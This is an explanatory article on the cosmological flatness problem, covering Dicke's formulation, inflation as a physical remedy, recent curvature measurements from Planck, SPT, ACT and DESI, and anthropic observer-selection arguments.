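# The cosmological flatness problem: inflation, observer selection and the doubts about whether it is a problem

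## Why a density so close to critical looked like a coincidence

The flatness problem concerns the average density of the universe. That density is very close to the critical density, at which space has no overall curvature and follows the geometry taught in school. In the standard equations, any departure from the critical density grows for most of cosmic history. A universe that is still nearly flat after almost fourteen billion years must therefore have been extraordinarily close to flat in its first moments. Robert Dicke, the Princeton physicist who raised the problem in 1969, saw "no fundamental theoretical reason for such a fine balance".

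The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies recede from us at speeds proportional to their distances, and observers in any other galaxy would see the same pattern. Cosmologists describe the expansion with the scale factor, a, which is the relative size of the universe at a given time, and the Hubble rate, H, which is the fractional rate at which a grows. Gravity pulls against the expansion. Whether it can stop the expansion depends on the density of matter for a given expansion rate, much as whether a stone thrown up from a planet falls back or escapes depends on its speed.

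The dividing line is the critical density, 3H²/8πG, where G is Newton's gravitational constant. Today it comes to roughly 10⁻²⁶ kilograms per cubic metre, the equivalent of five or six hydrogen atoms. The density parameter, Ω, is the actual density divided by the critical one. If Ω is greater than 1, space is closed: it curves like the surface of a sphere, and lines that start out parallel converge. If Ω is less than 1, space is open and such lines spread apart. At exactly 1 space is flat. (Some authors use the curvature parameter, Ω_k = 1 − Ω, as does the Open University's *Unsolved problems in cosmology*; it is positive for an open universe.)

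All this assumes a Friedmann model, a universe that is the same everywhere and in every direction and obeys general relativity. Its expansion follows the Friedmann equation. In words, the square of the expansion rate equals a term for the density minus a term for the curvature:

H² = (8πG/3)ρ − kc²/a²

Here ρ is the total density, c is the speed of light, and k is a constant, positive for a closed universe, zero for a flat one and negative for an open one. Dividing through by H² turns the density term into Ω, and a little rearranging gives the relation on which the whole problem rests:

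|Ω − 1| = |k|c²/(aH)²

Since k and c are constant, the departure from flatness depends only on aH, the rate at which the scale factor grows. When the expansion slows, aH falls and the departure increases. The only exception is a universe with k = 0, where Ω always equals 1.

### How a small departure grows

For the first tens of thousands of years, radiation had a higher energy density than matter. The density of radiation falls as a⁻⁴, because expansion both spreads the photons out and stretches their wavelengths. The Friedmann equation then makes a grow as t^(1/2), where t is the age of the universe, so aH falls as t^(−1/2). Since |Ω − 1| is proportional to 1/(aH)², it grows in proportion to t. The density of matter falls more slowly, as a⁻³. Once matter dominates, a grows as t^(2/3), aH falls as t^(−1/3), and |Ω − 1| grows as t^(2/3).

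We can apply these rules backwards in time with real numbers, as Holman (2018) does in *How Problematic is the Near-Euclidean Spatial Geometry of the Large-Scale Universe?* If Ω today is about 0.3, it differs from 1 by something of order 1. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old (4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds), and matter began to dominate over radiation at about 40,000 years (1.3 × 10¹² seconds). The age at that time was about 3 × 10⁻⁶ of today's, so the deviation of Ω from 1 was smaller by the two-thirds power of that, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. From then back to one second, the deviation shrinks in proportion to the age, by a further factor of 8 × 10⁻¹³. Multiplying the two factors shows that Ω at one second differed from 1 by about 1 part in 10¹⁶.

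Physicists expect general relativity to fail before the Planck time, about 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Extending the calculation back to that time shrinks the deviation by another 43 powers of ten, to 1 part in 10⁵⁹. If today's deviation is only 0.001, closer to what modern measurements allow, the deviation at the Planck time was 1 part in 10⁶².

The published exponents differ slightly. *Cosmic Inflation* (2019) gives a growth factor of about 10⁵⁷ since the Planck time, while *Lecture Notes in Cosmology* (2018) gets 10⁶⁰ from the growth in the scale factor, counting the 28 powers of ten under radiation twice and adding about four under matter. Holman attributes such differences to the method of calculation and the date chosen for the change from radiation to matter domination. A difference of three powers of ten does not affect the argument.

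Holman also raises a more serious worry, that the powers of t come from the exactly flat solutions, so the calculation assumes flatness in order to show how special flatness is. Brawer (1996), in *Inflationary Cosmology and the Horizon and Flatness Problems*, avoids this by following the ratio (Ω − 1)/Ω instead. If there is no cosmological constant, this ratio grows exactly as a² under radiation and exactly as a under matter, however curved the universe becomes. Using it hardly changes the answer at one second.

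Ω does not have to keep moving away from 1. The cosmological constant, Λ, is an energy density of empty space that stays the same as space expands. Once it makes the expansion accelerate, aH rises and Ω moves back towards 1, as UNLV's *The flatness problem* notes. In our universe the acceleration began too recently to change the figures for the early universe much.

### Dicke in 1969, Dicke and Peebles in 1979

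The earliest published statement of the puzzle that Brawer could find is in the Jayne Lectures, which Dicke gave to a general audience in 1969. Dicke discussed it briefly in the final lecture, just after a related puzzle, now called the horizon problem, about how regions too far apart ever to have exchanged signals came to look so alike. He observed that the curvature term was too small to distinguish from zero, given how poorly astronomers knew the density. Yet when nuclear reactions were under way in the early fireball, the density term had been at least 10¹³ times greater than it is now. Dicke asked how the explosion had started with such precision.

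According to Dicke, if the fireball had expanded 0.1 per cent faster, the universe would now be expanding 3,000 times as fast as it is. If it had expanded 0.1 per cent more slowly, the universe would have stopped growing at three millionths of its present radius and then collapsed. Density goes as the inverse cube of the radius, so even at its largest such a universe would have been more than 10¹⁶ times as dense as ours. Dicke said it would not have lasted long enough for stars to form. Helbig (2021), who quotes the passage in full in the review *Arguments against the flatness problem in classical cosmology*, points out that Dicke changed only the expansion rate and kept the age of the fireball fixed.

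Ten years later Dicke and his former student Jim Peebles returned to the subject in a chapter for a volume marking Einstein's centenary, describing a "remarkable balance of mass density and expansion rate". The data were poor, so Dicke and Peebles said only that the matter term in the Friedmann equation was unlikely to be less than 3 per cent of the curvature term. Even so, one second after the Big Bang the matter term must have been about 14 orders of magnitude larger than the curvature term, so the expansion rate and density balanced to better than 1 part in 10¹⁴.

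Their figure is weaker than the 1 in 10¹⁶ worked out above because they allowed for a much emptier universe. If the matter term is 3 per cent of the curvature term, Ω is about 0.03 today and (Ω − 1)/Ω is about thirty in magnitude, rather than of order 1. At one second, this corresponds to a few parts in 10¹⁵, just inside their bound. The coincidence that first troubled people therefore came from applying the growth law to a loose present-day limit. In 1979 they knew that Ω was within a factor of perhaps thirty of 1, but not that it was within a per cent.

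One could avoid the coincidence by supposing that the curvature is exactly zero and always was. Dicke and Peebles found this attractive and credited it more or less to Einstein and the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter, who in 1932 proposed a flat model containing only matter. (Helbig thinks the credit is misplaced, because the 1932 paper left curvature out for lack of evidence and expected better data to determine its sign.) But Dicke and Peebles also saw a difficulty, because the universe is lumpy and the same equation applies roughly to each separate part of it. The balance therefore has to hold closely in each region, or space would have crumpled into irregular curvature and black holes of all sizes. It also cannot hold exactly in each region, since matter would then never have gathered into galaxies, and a balance that is extremely accurate but not exact is harder to attribute to simplicity.

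Both the lectures and the chapter took the cosmological constant, Λ, to be zero, as most cosmologists then did. If only matter contributes to the density, a flat universe must contain the full critical density of matter. Geometry then also determines whether a universe recollapses, as closed universes do, or expands for ever, as flat and open ones do. With a positive Λ, space can be flat with much less matter, and a closed universe can expand for ever.

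### Three questions under one name

People who argue about the flatness problem are often arguing about different versions of it. Holman and Helbig both insist on distinguishing these versions, which matters because an answer to one may not answer another.

The fine-tuning version of the problem concerns why Ω was so extraordinarily close to 1 in the early universe, given that it is somewhere near 1 now. Dicke raised this question in 1969 when he wondered at the precision of the initial explosion. The enormous exponents quoted in this version describe how small the early difference from 1 was.

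The instability version of the problem starts from the assumption that Ω was close to 1 in the early universe. The puzzle is why Ω, which tends to move away from 1, has not moved far from it by now. Helbig finds this puzzle stated explicitly in the 1979 chapter, in the remark about the present size of the two terms, but not in the 1969 lecture.

The time-scale version, or oldness problem, asks why the universe neither recollapsed nor thinned out long before stars could form. Helbig gives an example that makes the sensitivity vivid. In a flat universe of matter alone, the density at one second is about 795 million kilograms per cubic metre. Add a single kilogram to each cubic metre and the universe collapses after about a million years. Take one away and curvature takes over after about the same time, which stops the growth of structure. (Radiation, which dominated at one second in the real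 universe, would bring on either fate much sooner, since deviations grow faster under it.)

An answer to one version of the problem can leave another unanswered. A physical process that set Ω extremely near 1 in the first instant would answer the fine-tuning question. With Λ = 0, however, Ω would still eventually drift away from 1, and one could still ask why we are observing it before it has done so. Similarly, showing that a universe must last billions of years to contain observers would bear directly on the time-scale version, but it would not by itself explain why Ω differs from 1 by a thousandth when a tenth might have been close enough. Ω also does not determine a universe's age by itself, because two universes with the same Ω can differ in age by any factor if their Hubble rates differ.

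Helbig notes that cosmologists use "fine-tuning" to mean both that a small change in a quantity would have had large consequences and that its actual value was unlikely. The growth law establishes the first claim, but the second needs a further premise about which starting values were probable, and neither the 1969 passage nor the 1979 paragraphs supply one.

### A puzzle that few people worried about

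Physicists could have posed the problem in the 1930s, when they already had the Friedmann equation. Dicke and Peebles said they were passing on lore from those years, but Brawer, who wrote her MIT thesis on the history of the problem, could not trace it back beyond the late 1960s. She found fewer than six discussions published before 1981. One was by Stephen Hawking, who calculated in 1974 that slowing the expansion by 1 part in 10¹² when the temperature was 10¹⁰ degrees would have made the universe start to recollapse at 1/3000 of its present radius.

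In 1981 the particle physicist Alan Guth published the theory of inflation, a hypothetical early burst of accelerating expansion that would drive Ω towards 1. Guth had heard Dicke speak about the puzzle at Cornell; the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Robert Dicke* (1988) also mentions the lecture. But Guth was trying to explain why the theories of the day predicted far too many magnetic monopoles, a type of hypothetical particle, when he noticed one evening that his equations would also deal with Dicke's problem. His paper included an appendix meant to persuade sceptics that the problem was real.

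Brawer's main evidence is interviews that she and the physicist Alan Lightman conducted with 27 leading cosmologists between 1987 and 1990. Charles Misner, a relativity theorist, remembered hearing the puzzle from Dicke in 1969, thinking about it for a few hours and dismissing it. He changed his mind because inflation "turned the Dicke paradox into a standard physics problem", and he added that it did not matter for this purpose whether inflation was right. The astronomer Wal Sargent also changed his view, and the best reason he could give was that a possible explanation had made the question more credible.

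Hawking and the particle theorist Steven Weinberg, however, had both taken the puzzle seriously before inflation, though Weinberg concluded that space was probably exactly flat and saw nothing unnatural in that. Guth objected, in an interview that Brawer prints, that setting the average curvature to zero does not explain why the local departures from it were so tiny everywhere. Some researchers were never persuaded that there was a problem. The astrophysicist Margaret Geller said, "I think it's a non-problem," arguing that there is one universe, it has a density, and the thing to do is measure it.

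Guth recalled that particle physicists accepted the problem at once, because their working rule was that a very large pure number needs an explanation. Astrophysicists, he found, were hard to persuade that the near-flatness of the early universe needed explaining, because they had known about it for years and valued it for simplifying their calculations.

Some of these memories are twenty years old, and Brawer warns that scientists tend to recall the past through their present opinions. But her reading of the literature agrees with the memories, and she points out that no new measurement or theoretical result about Ω itself appeared in 1981 to explain the sudden interest. Helbig's finding that nobody cited the 1979 chapter before Guth is weaker support, because Guth's citation came only about two years after the chapter appeared, and many researchers could not easily get the book.

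## Inflation as a physical cause, and the measurements that test it

Guth proposed a different history of the early universe, in which the starting density hardly mattered. He circulated the proposal as a preprint, *The Inflationary Universe*, in July 1980 and published it as *Inflationary universe* in January 1981. He started with the range that astronomers could then safely give for the present value of Ω, between 0.01 and 10. Running the standard equations back to a temperature of 10¹⁷ GeV, he found that the expansion rate had to fit the density to 1 part in 10⁵⁵. (Particle physicists give temperatures as energies; this one is about a hundredth of the temperature at which general relativity should fail.) For 1 MeV, roughly one second after the Big Bang, he got 1 part in 10¹⁵, close to Dicke and Peebles's figure.

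Those figures assume that the entropy of an expanding region stays constant. Entropy here is roughly a count of particles, mostly photons and neutrinos. Guth calculated that a region as large as the universe's radius of curvature must contain at least 10⁸⁶ units of it today. If the entropy never changed, the universe had to start with that much, and so had to start very flat. But if some process produced nearly all the entropy later, the universe could have begun with an entropy of about 1 and a density far from critical.

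### How a false vacuum flattens space

Guth found such a process in grand unified theories, which treat three of the four forces of nature as one force at very high energies. In these theories, the fields that fill space settle into a new, lower-energy state when the universe cools below a critical temperature, around 10¹⁴ GeV, much as water freezes. If bubbles of the new state were slow to form, the universe could supercool, just as very pure, still water can stay liquid well below its freezing point.

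As the universe supercooled, its radiation thinned out until almost all the remaining energy was that of the false vacuum, the old state of the fields. Expansion does not dilute this energy, because every new cubic metre of space contains the same amount. When hot gas expands, it pushes on its surroundings and loses energy, but an expanding region of false vacuum gains energy in proportion to its volume. Energy conservation then requires a negative pressure equal in size to the energy density ρ, so p = −ρ in units where the speed of light is 1. In general relativity pressure gravitates too, and the acceleration of the expansion is proportional to −(ρ + 3p). For the false vacuum this equals +2ρ, so gravity speeds up the expansion.

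In the Friedmann equation, the density term now stays constant while the curvature term falls as 1/a², so H settles at a constant value and a grows exponentially. Eventually the bubbles form, the fields drop into their new state, and the energy they release reheats the universe to about the critical temperature. The ordinary hot Big Bang then follows. Since temperature falls in proportion to 1/a, a universe that supercools by 28 orders of magnitude also grows by 28 orders of magnitude, which Guth calculated would be enough to remove the fine-tuning.

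In the relation |Ω − 1| = |k|c²/(aH)², |Ω − 1| shrinks as 1/a² while H is constant. It therefore falls by a factor of e² (about 7.4) in each e-fold, and by e^(−2N) over N e-folds. Sixty e-folds reduce it by a factor of e^(−120), or about 10⁻⁵². Guth needed a reduction of about 10⁻⁵⁵ for a hot phase beginning at 10¹⁷ GeV. Because the deviation shrinks as the square of the expansion, his minimum growth factor was 3 × 10²⁷, or 63 e-folds. If the hot phase began at 10¹⁴ GeV instead, a deviation of 10⁻⁴⁹ would be small enough, and 56 e-folds would produce it. At that energy an e-fold takes about 3 × 10⁻³⁴ seconds, so inflation could last only 2 × 10⁻³² seconds.

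Inflation stretches any initial curvature until it is too slight to notice, but it does not make k zero. Inflation can also last longer than the minimum, and a few dozen extra e-folds would keep Ω indistinguishable from 1 today and for a very long time to come. The mechanism therefore deals with the instability version of the problem as well as the fine-tuning version.

### Why the first version failed

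Guth explained in the same paper why this version was probably wrong. Space expands enough only if the bubbles form slowly compared with the expansion, but then they never fill space. Guth described them gathering in finite clusters, each surrounded by false vacuum that keeps inflating. A bubble's energy is in its wall and turns into heat only when walls collide, and the largest bubbles in a cluster meet too few others of their own size for that to happen. The resulting universe would be far lumpier than the one we observe. Guth published anyway, hoping someone else would find a way around the problem.

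In 1982 Andrei Linde, and independently Andreas Albrecht and Paul Steinhardt, proposed a version of inflation in which a field called the inflaton rolls slowly down a nearly flat stretch of its energy curve, instead of staying trapped behind a barrier. While it rolls, its energy density, and therefore H, stays almost constant. When the curve steepens, inflation ends and the field's energy turns into particles. The whole visible universe fits inside one smooth region, so no bubble walls need to collide. The e-fold arithmetic is almost unchanged.

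### Whether inflation can begin from a rough start

A closed universe might collapse before inflation begins. In Guth's equations, a closed universe with too much curvature stops expanding at around the critical temperature and then contracts. He thought that a closed universe was unlikely to escape this, whereas an open one could inflate without trouble. By the growth law, |Ω − 1| grows by a factor of a million as the temperature falls by a factor of a thousand, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁴ GeV. A closed universe would therefore have to start within about one part in a million of the critical density to survive until inflation. This is still fine-tuning, though far less than one part in 10⁵⁵.

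Linde proposed that inflation begins at the Planck density, the highest at which general relativity might apply, so that the universe has no time to collapse first. *Inflation, Open Universes, and Dark Energy* (Chudaykin, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026), which Linde co-wrote, argues that a single patch about one Planck length across is then enough to start inflation, provided the inflaton's energy dominates inside it.

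But the data have increasingly disfavoured the models in which this is easiest. In 2013 maps from the European satellite Planck favoured models whose energy curve levels off at a low plateau. On such a plateau, inflation can begin only after the density has dropped to about 10⁻¹⁰ of the Planck density, and a patch of space must remain suitable for inflation until then. In *Inflationary paradigm in trouble after Planck2013*, Anna Ijjas, Steinhardt (who had helped invent the theory but was by then a leading critic of it) and Abraham Loeb argued that this made the problem of initial conditions worse.

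Guth, Kaiser and Nomura (2013), in *Inflationary Paradigm after Planck 2013*, replied that these conclusions rested on several problematic assumptions. They also pointed out that Planck's results, including the value of Ω_k, closely matched inflation's predictions. But that match bears on what inflation would do once under way, and the critics were asking how likely it was to start. Chowdhury, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Inflation after Planck*, reviewed the criticisms and concluded that Planck had strengthened the case for inflation, while conceding that important questions remained open.

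Simulations can address part of this. Around 1990 Dalia Goldwirth and Tsvi Piran solved Einstein's equations numerically for a lumpy inflaton field, and found that a patch had to be several times wider than the natural length scale of inflation (roughly c/H) to inflate. A smaller patch disperses or collapses. Later groups simulated three-dimensional boxes whose opposite faces join up, with more encouraging results. When the energy curve has a long flat stretch, the densest lumps fall into black holes and most of the remaining space inflates around them. Models with a short flat stretch need a much smoother start.

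*Starting inflation in asymptotically flat spacetimes* (Brady, Baumgarte and Clough, 2026) explains why such boxes may bias results in inflation's favour. Joining the faces forces one measure of spatial curvature to average to zero and the whole box to be expanding or contracting from the start. Critics have followed regions that are initially strongly curved, which they consider more typical, and found that these tend not to inflate. Brady and colleagues removed the box and placed a single spherical bump of inflaton field in otherwise empty, flat space. The bump was tall enough to give 60 e-folds if it extended everywhere, and they varied its width and the share of its energy that went into curving space. Consistent with the earlier result, the bump had to be several times wider than the inflationary scale to inflate.

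Their set-up covers only one energy curve, perfectly round bumps and a field that starts at rest. In the more favourable simulations, as Chudaykin and colleagues state the result, inflation eventually begins if the universe is flat or open on average. That is good evidence that inflation can begin despite lumps, but it leaves out closed universes that collapse before inflation can start. This is the bigger gap for the flatness problem, and nobody knows how common such universes would be.

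### The missing 70 per cent

For most of its first two decades, inflation seemed to fail its most direct observational test. The theory predicted Ω = 1, but surveys of galaxies and clusters found only enough matter for about 0.3. By the mid-1990s the evidence for the lower figure looked convincing, and some theorists modified inflation to fit it. In their "open inflation" models, a long first stage of inflation makes space smooth, and a bubble then forms by quantum tunnelling. The inside of the bubble is an open universe, and a second stage of just the right length brings its density up to 0.3 of critical. This requires a sharp spike in an otherwise gentle energy curve, and Chudaykin and colleagues admit that such models "would not win a beauty contest".

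The surveys had been right about matter, but the universe also contained something else. In 1998 two teams found that distant exploding stars were fainter, and so further away, than they should be in a universe whose expansion was slowing down. The expansion was accelerating, and something that behaves like a cosmological constant made up roughly the other 0.7. Two years later a balloon-borne telescope, BOOMERanG, measured the geometry of space more directly. *New results concerning the curvature of the Universe* (2026) counts its findings among the first strong evidence that space is flat.

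### Measuring curvature with spots in the sky

BOOMERanG observed the cosmic microwave background, the radiation released when the universe was about 380,000 years old and first became transparent. Until then, sound waves travelled through the hot gas, and the distance they covered set a characteristic size for the hot and cold spots in the radiation. Physicists calculate that this distance, stretched by the later expansion of the universe, is about 147 megaparsecs (480 million light years) today.

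We therefore have a ruler of known length at a known stage of cosmic history, and the angle it covers depends on the shape of space. In flat space, the angle is the ruler's length divided by its distance. In closed space, light rays from its two ends bend towards each other on the way to us, so the ruler looks bigger. In open space it looks smaller. The formula replaces the distance, in units of the curvature radius, with its sine in a closed universe and its hyperbolic sine in an open one. The observed angle is about 0.6 degrees, slightly wider than the full Moon, and matches the prediction for a flat universe. With Ω = 0.3 and no cosmological constant, the spots would be about half as wide.

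The angle is now known to within 0.03 per cent, and an Ω_k of 0.01 would change it by more than 1 per cent. But the microwave background alone constrains Ω_k much less tightly than these figures suggest, because the angle also depends on how far away the ruler is, and so on the whole history of the expansion. A slightly closed universe with more matter and a lower Hubble rate can produce almost the same pattern of spots as a flat one, which cosmologists call the geometric degeneracy.

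There are two main ways to break it. The first uses gravitational lensing, in which matter along the light's path slightly distorts the spots, and the distortion shows how much matter there is. The second looks for the same ruler closer to us, because the sound waves also left galaxies slightly more likely to lie that distance apart. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona has mapped this pattern, known as baryon acoustic oscillations, at a series of distances. *Reanalyzing DESI DR1* (2025) finds that adding DESI's measurements shrinks the uncertainty on Ω_k by a factor of 5.5.

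### A hint of a closed universe, then of an open one

Planck's 2018 data on the temperature and polarisation of the cosmic microwave background gave Ω_k = −0.044, a closed universe, with flatness outside the 99 per cent range. Eleonora Di Valentino, Alessandro Melchiorri and Joseph Silk called this a possible crisis for cosmology. The data favoured a closed universe because the spots in the background looked more blurred by lensing than the standard model predicts, and a closed universe with more matter would blur them more. When Planck's direct measurement of the lensing was included, the figure moved closer to zero, at −0.0106 ± 0.0065, and with the galaxy maps of the time it was 0.0007 ± 0.0019. *The open-Universe signal* (Wu, 2026) gives these values and the critics' objection that data sets that disagree should not be combined.

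Later data have mostly resolved the complaint. A reanalysis of Planck's final data release gave a curvature parameter of −0.012 ± 0.010. *SPT-3G D1* (2025) reports that independent data from two ground-based telescopes, the South Pole Telescope (SPT) and the Atacama Cosmology Telescope (ACT), together give almost exactly zero. The blurring in Planck's data was probably a statistical fluctuation or a flaw.

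Combinations of data that include DESI hint in the opposite direction, towards a slightly open universe. The hint appears in the 2025 SPT paper and in two analyses from July and August 2026. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) adds distant gas clouds seen against quasars, and *SPT-3G D1* (2026) adds new lensing measurements. The last column below gives the distance from flatness in standard deviations (σ). Chance alone produces a gap of 2σ or more about one time in twenty.

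| Data | Ω_k | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPT + ACT | −0.0006 (+0.0081, −0.0070) | *SPT-3G D1*, 2025 | 0.1σ |
| Planck + ACT + SPT, with new lensing | −0.0048 ± 0.0048 | *SPT-3G D1*, 2026 | 1.0σ |
| DESI alone | 0.051 ± 0.032 | *DESI DR2 Results IV* | 1.5σ |
| SPT + ACT + DESI | 0.0051 ± 0.0017 | *SPT-3G D1*, 2025 | 3.0σ |
| Planck + ACT + SPT + DESI | 0.0021 ± 0.0011 | *DESI DR2 Results IV* | 2.0σ |
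| The same, with new lensing | 0.0021 ± 0.0011 | *SPT-3G D1*, 2026 | 1.9σ |
| The same, with DESI's fuller clustering data | 0.0030 ± 0.0011 | Chudaykin and colleagues | 2.7σ |
| The same plus supernovae, dark energy free to vary | 0.0017 ± 0.0013 | Chudaykin and colleagues | 1.5σ |

(The last four rows use slightly different versions of the data, and they overlap too much to count as separate confirmations.)

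The preference for an open universe arises because DESI's distances are slightly shorter than the microwave background implies in the standard model, and they point to less matter. *It's All Ok* (2025) shows that a little negative curvature reconciles the two datasets. Dark energy (the general name for whatever drives the acceleration) can also reconcile them if its density changes over time, and this fits somewhat better. When Chudaykin and colleagues let dark energy vary, most of the evidence for curvature disappears. In *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), the mismatch between the two datasets is 2.4σ, but it drops below 2σ with a different statistical treatment of Planck's data.

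*Do low-redshift observations open the doors to an open universe?* (2025) reports a stronger preference, of up to 5σ, but that figure relied on a supernova catalogue that has since been recalibrated. *DESI DR2 Results IV* gets 2.2σ with the new version. Wu left out the microwave background and found Ω_k = 0.049 ± 0.037 in the standard model. The preference disappeared in all four alternative models of dark matter or dark energy that Wu tried.

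Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, went further and assumed no model of dark energy. They compared supernova distances with distances calculated from the measured expansion rate, so that any mismatch would be due to curvature. Three supernova catalogues gave Ω_k of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.26, each about 2σ from flat. These values are weak evidence for an open universe, because their error bars are about a hundred times wider than those of the combined fits, too wide to distinguish an Ω_k of 0.002 or 0.003 from zero. The three results are also not independent, since they use the same DESI data, and with one catalogue the sign flips when the nearby supernovae are left out. At the moment the safest reading is that |Ω_k| is below about 0.005 and that nobody has detected curvature.

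### What flatness can show about inflation

Inflation's supporters stuck to Ω = 1 when the evidence pointed to 0.3, and they turned out to be right. That deserves some credit, but how much is hard to say, because others had by then built versions of inflation that would have fitted 0.3, and because Dicke and Peebles had found an exactly flat universe attractive before inflation existed. We should see a flat universe if inflation lasted long enough, but we would also see one if space had been flat from the beginning, and measuring Ω_k more precisely cannot distinguish between these explanations. The stronger evidence for inflation comes from predictions that flatness alone does not imply, such as how the strength of the early density ripples changes with their size.

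Better limits on curvature also add little to what we know about how long inflation lasted. If Ω was far from 1 before inflation, about sixty e-folds are needed to bring today's |Ω_k| down to about 1, and only three more to bring it down to 0.002.

For the same reason, a confirmed value of 0.002 or 0.003 would be awkward for inflation but would not refute it. The curvature radius would be about 20 times c/H, or about six times the distance to the edge of the visible universe, and inflation would have had to stop within a few e-folds of the minimum. Most models do not explain why it would stop there, although some theorists have looked for an explanation in the conditions galaxies need. But a slightly open universe would also make some of the simplest models fit the data better. Chudaykin and colleagues find that allowing for curvature changes the inferred pattern of density ripples and reduces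 its disagreement with the model Alexei Starobinsky proposed in 1980 from 4.7σ to 2.3σ.

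## Which densities allow observers, and how much that explains

Eight years before Guth published the theory of inflation, Collins and Hawking (1973), in *Why is the universe isotropic?*, proposed a different answer to the flatness problem. They pointed out that intelligent life needs galaxies, and that galaxies form only in a universe that expands at close to the critical rate. If there are many universes, we should expect to find ourselves in one that expands at close to that rate. This is observer selection, or anthropic reasoning, which takes into account that people can observe only conditions in which they can exist.

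Collins and Hawking were mainly interested in why the universe looks so similar in every direction. Assuming that Λ is zero, they compared universes that are the same everywhere but may expand faster along one direction than another. They found that the universes that even out in the long run have measure zero among all the possibilities, which means roughly that a universe chosen at random would have no chance of being one of them.

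The following year, Hawking compared open, flat and closed universes in *The Anisotropy of the Universe at Large Times*. In an open universe, some distortions grow once matter has become too thin for its gravity to affect the expansion. In a flat universe they die away, although *The Isotropy of Compact Universes* notes that Collins and Hawking proved this only for universes that start close to the flat model and contain matter without pressure. In a closed universe the distortions shrink until expansion stops, but a strongly closed universe stops expanding too soon. A universe as old as ours should therefore look about the same in every direction only if it is nearly flat.

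To explain the flatness, Hawking turned to selection, because he doubted that any early process could have set the expansion rate when the differences that mattered were so tiny. He supposed that universes exist with every possible starting condition. Those that expand too slowly recollapse before life can evolve. In those that expand too fast, slightly denser patches go on expanding with everything else and never form stars or galaxies. The 1973 answer to why the universe is isotropic, quoted in the *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"* (2011), was "because we are here". Hawking put the word "explanation" in quotation marks.

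### What Dicke and Carter contributed

Hawking credited the idea to Dicke and to Brandon Carter, another Cambridge physicist. Bettini's *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology* traces Dicke's part back to the late 1950s. In a 1958 lecture, Dicke argued that people could exist only when the universe was older than about a billion years, by which time stars had made the heavier elements, and younger than 10¹⁴ years, when the last stars go out. In 1961 he wrote that the age we observe is "limited by the criteria for the existence of physicists". So when Dicke raised the flatness puzzle in 1969, he had already published the kind of reasoning Hawking would use to answer it. But Dicke's argument needed only one universe, since any long-lived universe passes through the right age.

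Carter applied the reasoning to properties of the universe as a whole in a 1970 talk at Princeton, which he wrote up for publication four years later. *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* limits the curvature from both sides. A closed universe has to last at least as long as a typical star. In an open one, the curvature term had to be very small compared with the density when matter and radiation decoupled, or the denser patches would have had too much kinetic energy to stop expanding. Together the two limits imply that the density today should be within about an order of magnitude of the critical density.

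Carter called this a prediction, and thought one could turn it into an explanation only "as a last resort", by supposing that an ensemble of universes exists. Even a rigorous argument of this kind would "not be completely satisfying from a physicist's point of view", because someone might still find a deeper theory, perhaps one that requires the curvature to be zero.

Selection can also work within a single universe. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), John Barrow and Frank Tipler considered an infinite, or at least enormous, universe whose density varies from place to place. Regions too far apart to have exchanged light would behave like separate Friedmann models, and life would arise only in those close to the critical density. Bettini found an earlier version of the general idea in the work of the English physicist Samuel Tolver Preston, who suggested in 1879 that we live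 in an unusually hot part of the universe because we could not live in the rest.

This version needs no other universes, but it doesn't explain why the flat region around us is so large. A galaxy like ours could form from a nearly flat region about ten million light years across, whereas the region we observe is nearly flat over tens of billions. If the density varied at random, small flat patches should greatly outnumber large ones, and most observers would find that space stopped being nearly flat not far away. Inflation would solve this by stretching one small patch over everything we can see. As *Observational Indistinguishability and the Beginning of the Universe* (2026) points out, the rest of space could then be almost anything.

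### How much curvature galaxies can survive

In *Observational Consequences of a Landscape* (2005), Freivogel, Kleban and colleagues calculated the limit for open universes. They adapted a method that Weinberg used in 1987 to work out how large Λ could be before it stopped galaxies forming.

Galaxies grow from patches that start slightly denser than average. Suppose that at decoupling, when matter and radiation parted company, a patch is denser by a fraction δρ/ρ. Its extra gravity has by then slowed its expansion by a third of that fraction. The critical density depends on the square of the expansion rate, so the patch's own critical density is lower by two-thirds of the fraction. The patch's own Ω is therefore higher than the average by δρ/ρ plus two-thirds of δρ/ρ. If this takes it above 1, the patch eventually collapses like a small closed universe. Galaxies can therefore form only if,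 at decoupling,

1 − Ω < (5/3) δρ/ρ

A typical galaxy grew from a density fluctuation δρ/ρ of about 10⁻³ at decoupling, so it could form only if 1 − Ω was then below about 0.0017. With Λ = 0, the ratio (1 − Ω)/Ω grows in proportion to the scale factor, which has increased about 1,100 times since decoupling. The ratio must therefore be below about 1.8 today, which means Ω must be above roughly 0.35. Dwarf galaxies grew from stronger fluctuations, of about 10⁻², and could have formed even if Ω were now as low as 0.05. A positive Λ makes the limit stricter because it also drives matter apart.

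Freivogel and colleagues took the strength of the fluctuations from observation. If that strength also varies between universes, galaxies could form in more strongly curved space where the fluctuations are stronger, and the limit would be looser.

Buniy, Hsu and Zee note in *Does string theory predict an open universe?* that galaxies form readily in a closed universe, because positive curvature slows the expansion, but that the universe may recollapse before life evolves. They give no limit on the density, but we can estimate one. If a universe contains only matter, has the density ours had at decoupling, and must last ten billion years from beginning to end, then Ω − 1 at decoupling has to be below about 0.004. This is slightly looser than the limit for forming typical galaxies in an open universe. Buniy and colleagues add that longer-lived universes might contain more observers, which would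 favour flatter ones.

All these limits rule out too much curvature. *Anthropic Reasons for Non-Zero Flatness and Lambda* argues that there could also be too little, if some constants of nature change as the universe expands. But there is no convincing evidence that they do.

### Flatter than life requires

The main objection to explaining flatness by observer selection is that the universe is much flatter than observers require. Typical galaxies can form only if Ω is above 0.35, and measurements put it within about 0.005 of 1. At decoupling, the universe was at least 130 times flatter than typical galaxies require, and over a thousand times flatter than dwarf galaxies require. If inhabited universes were spread evenly over values of Ω between 0.35 and 1, fewer than one in a hundred would be as flat as ours.

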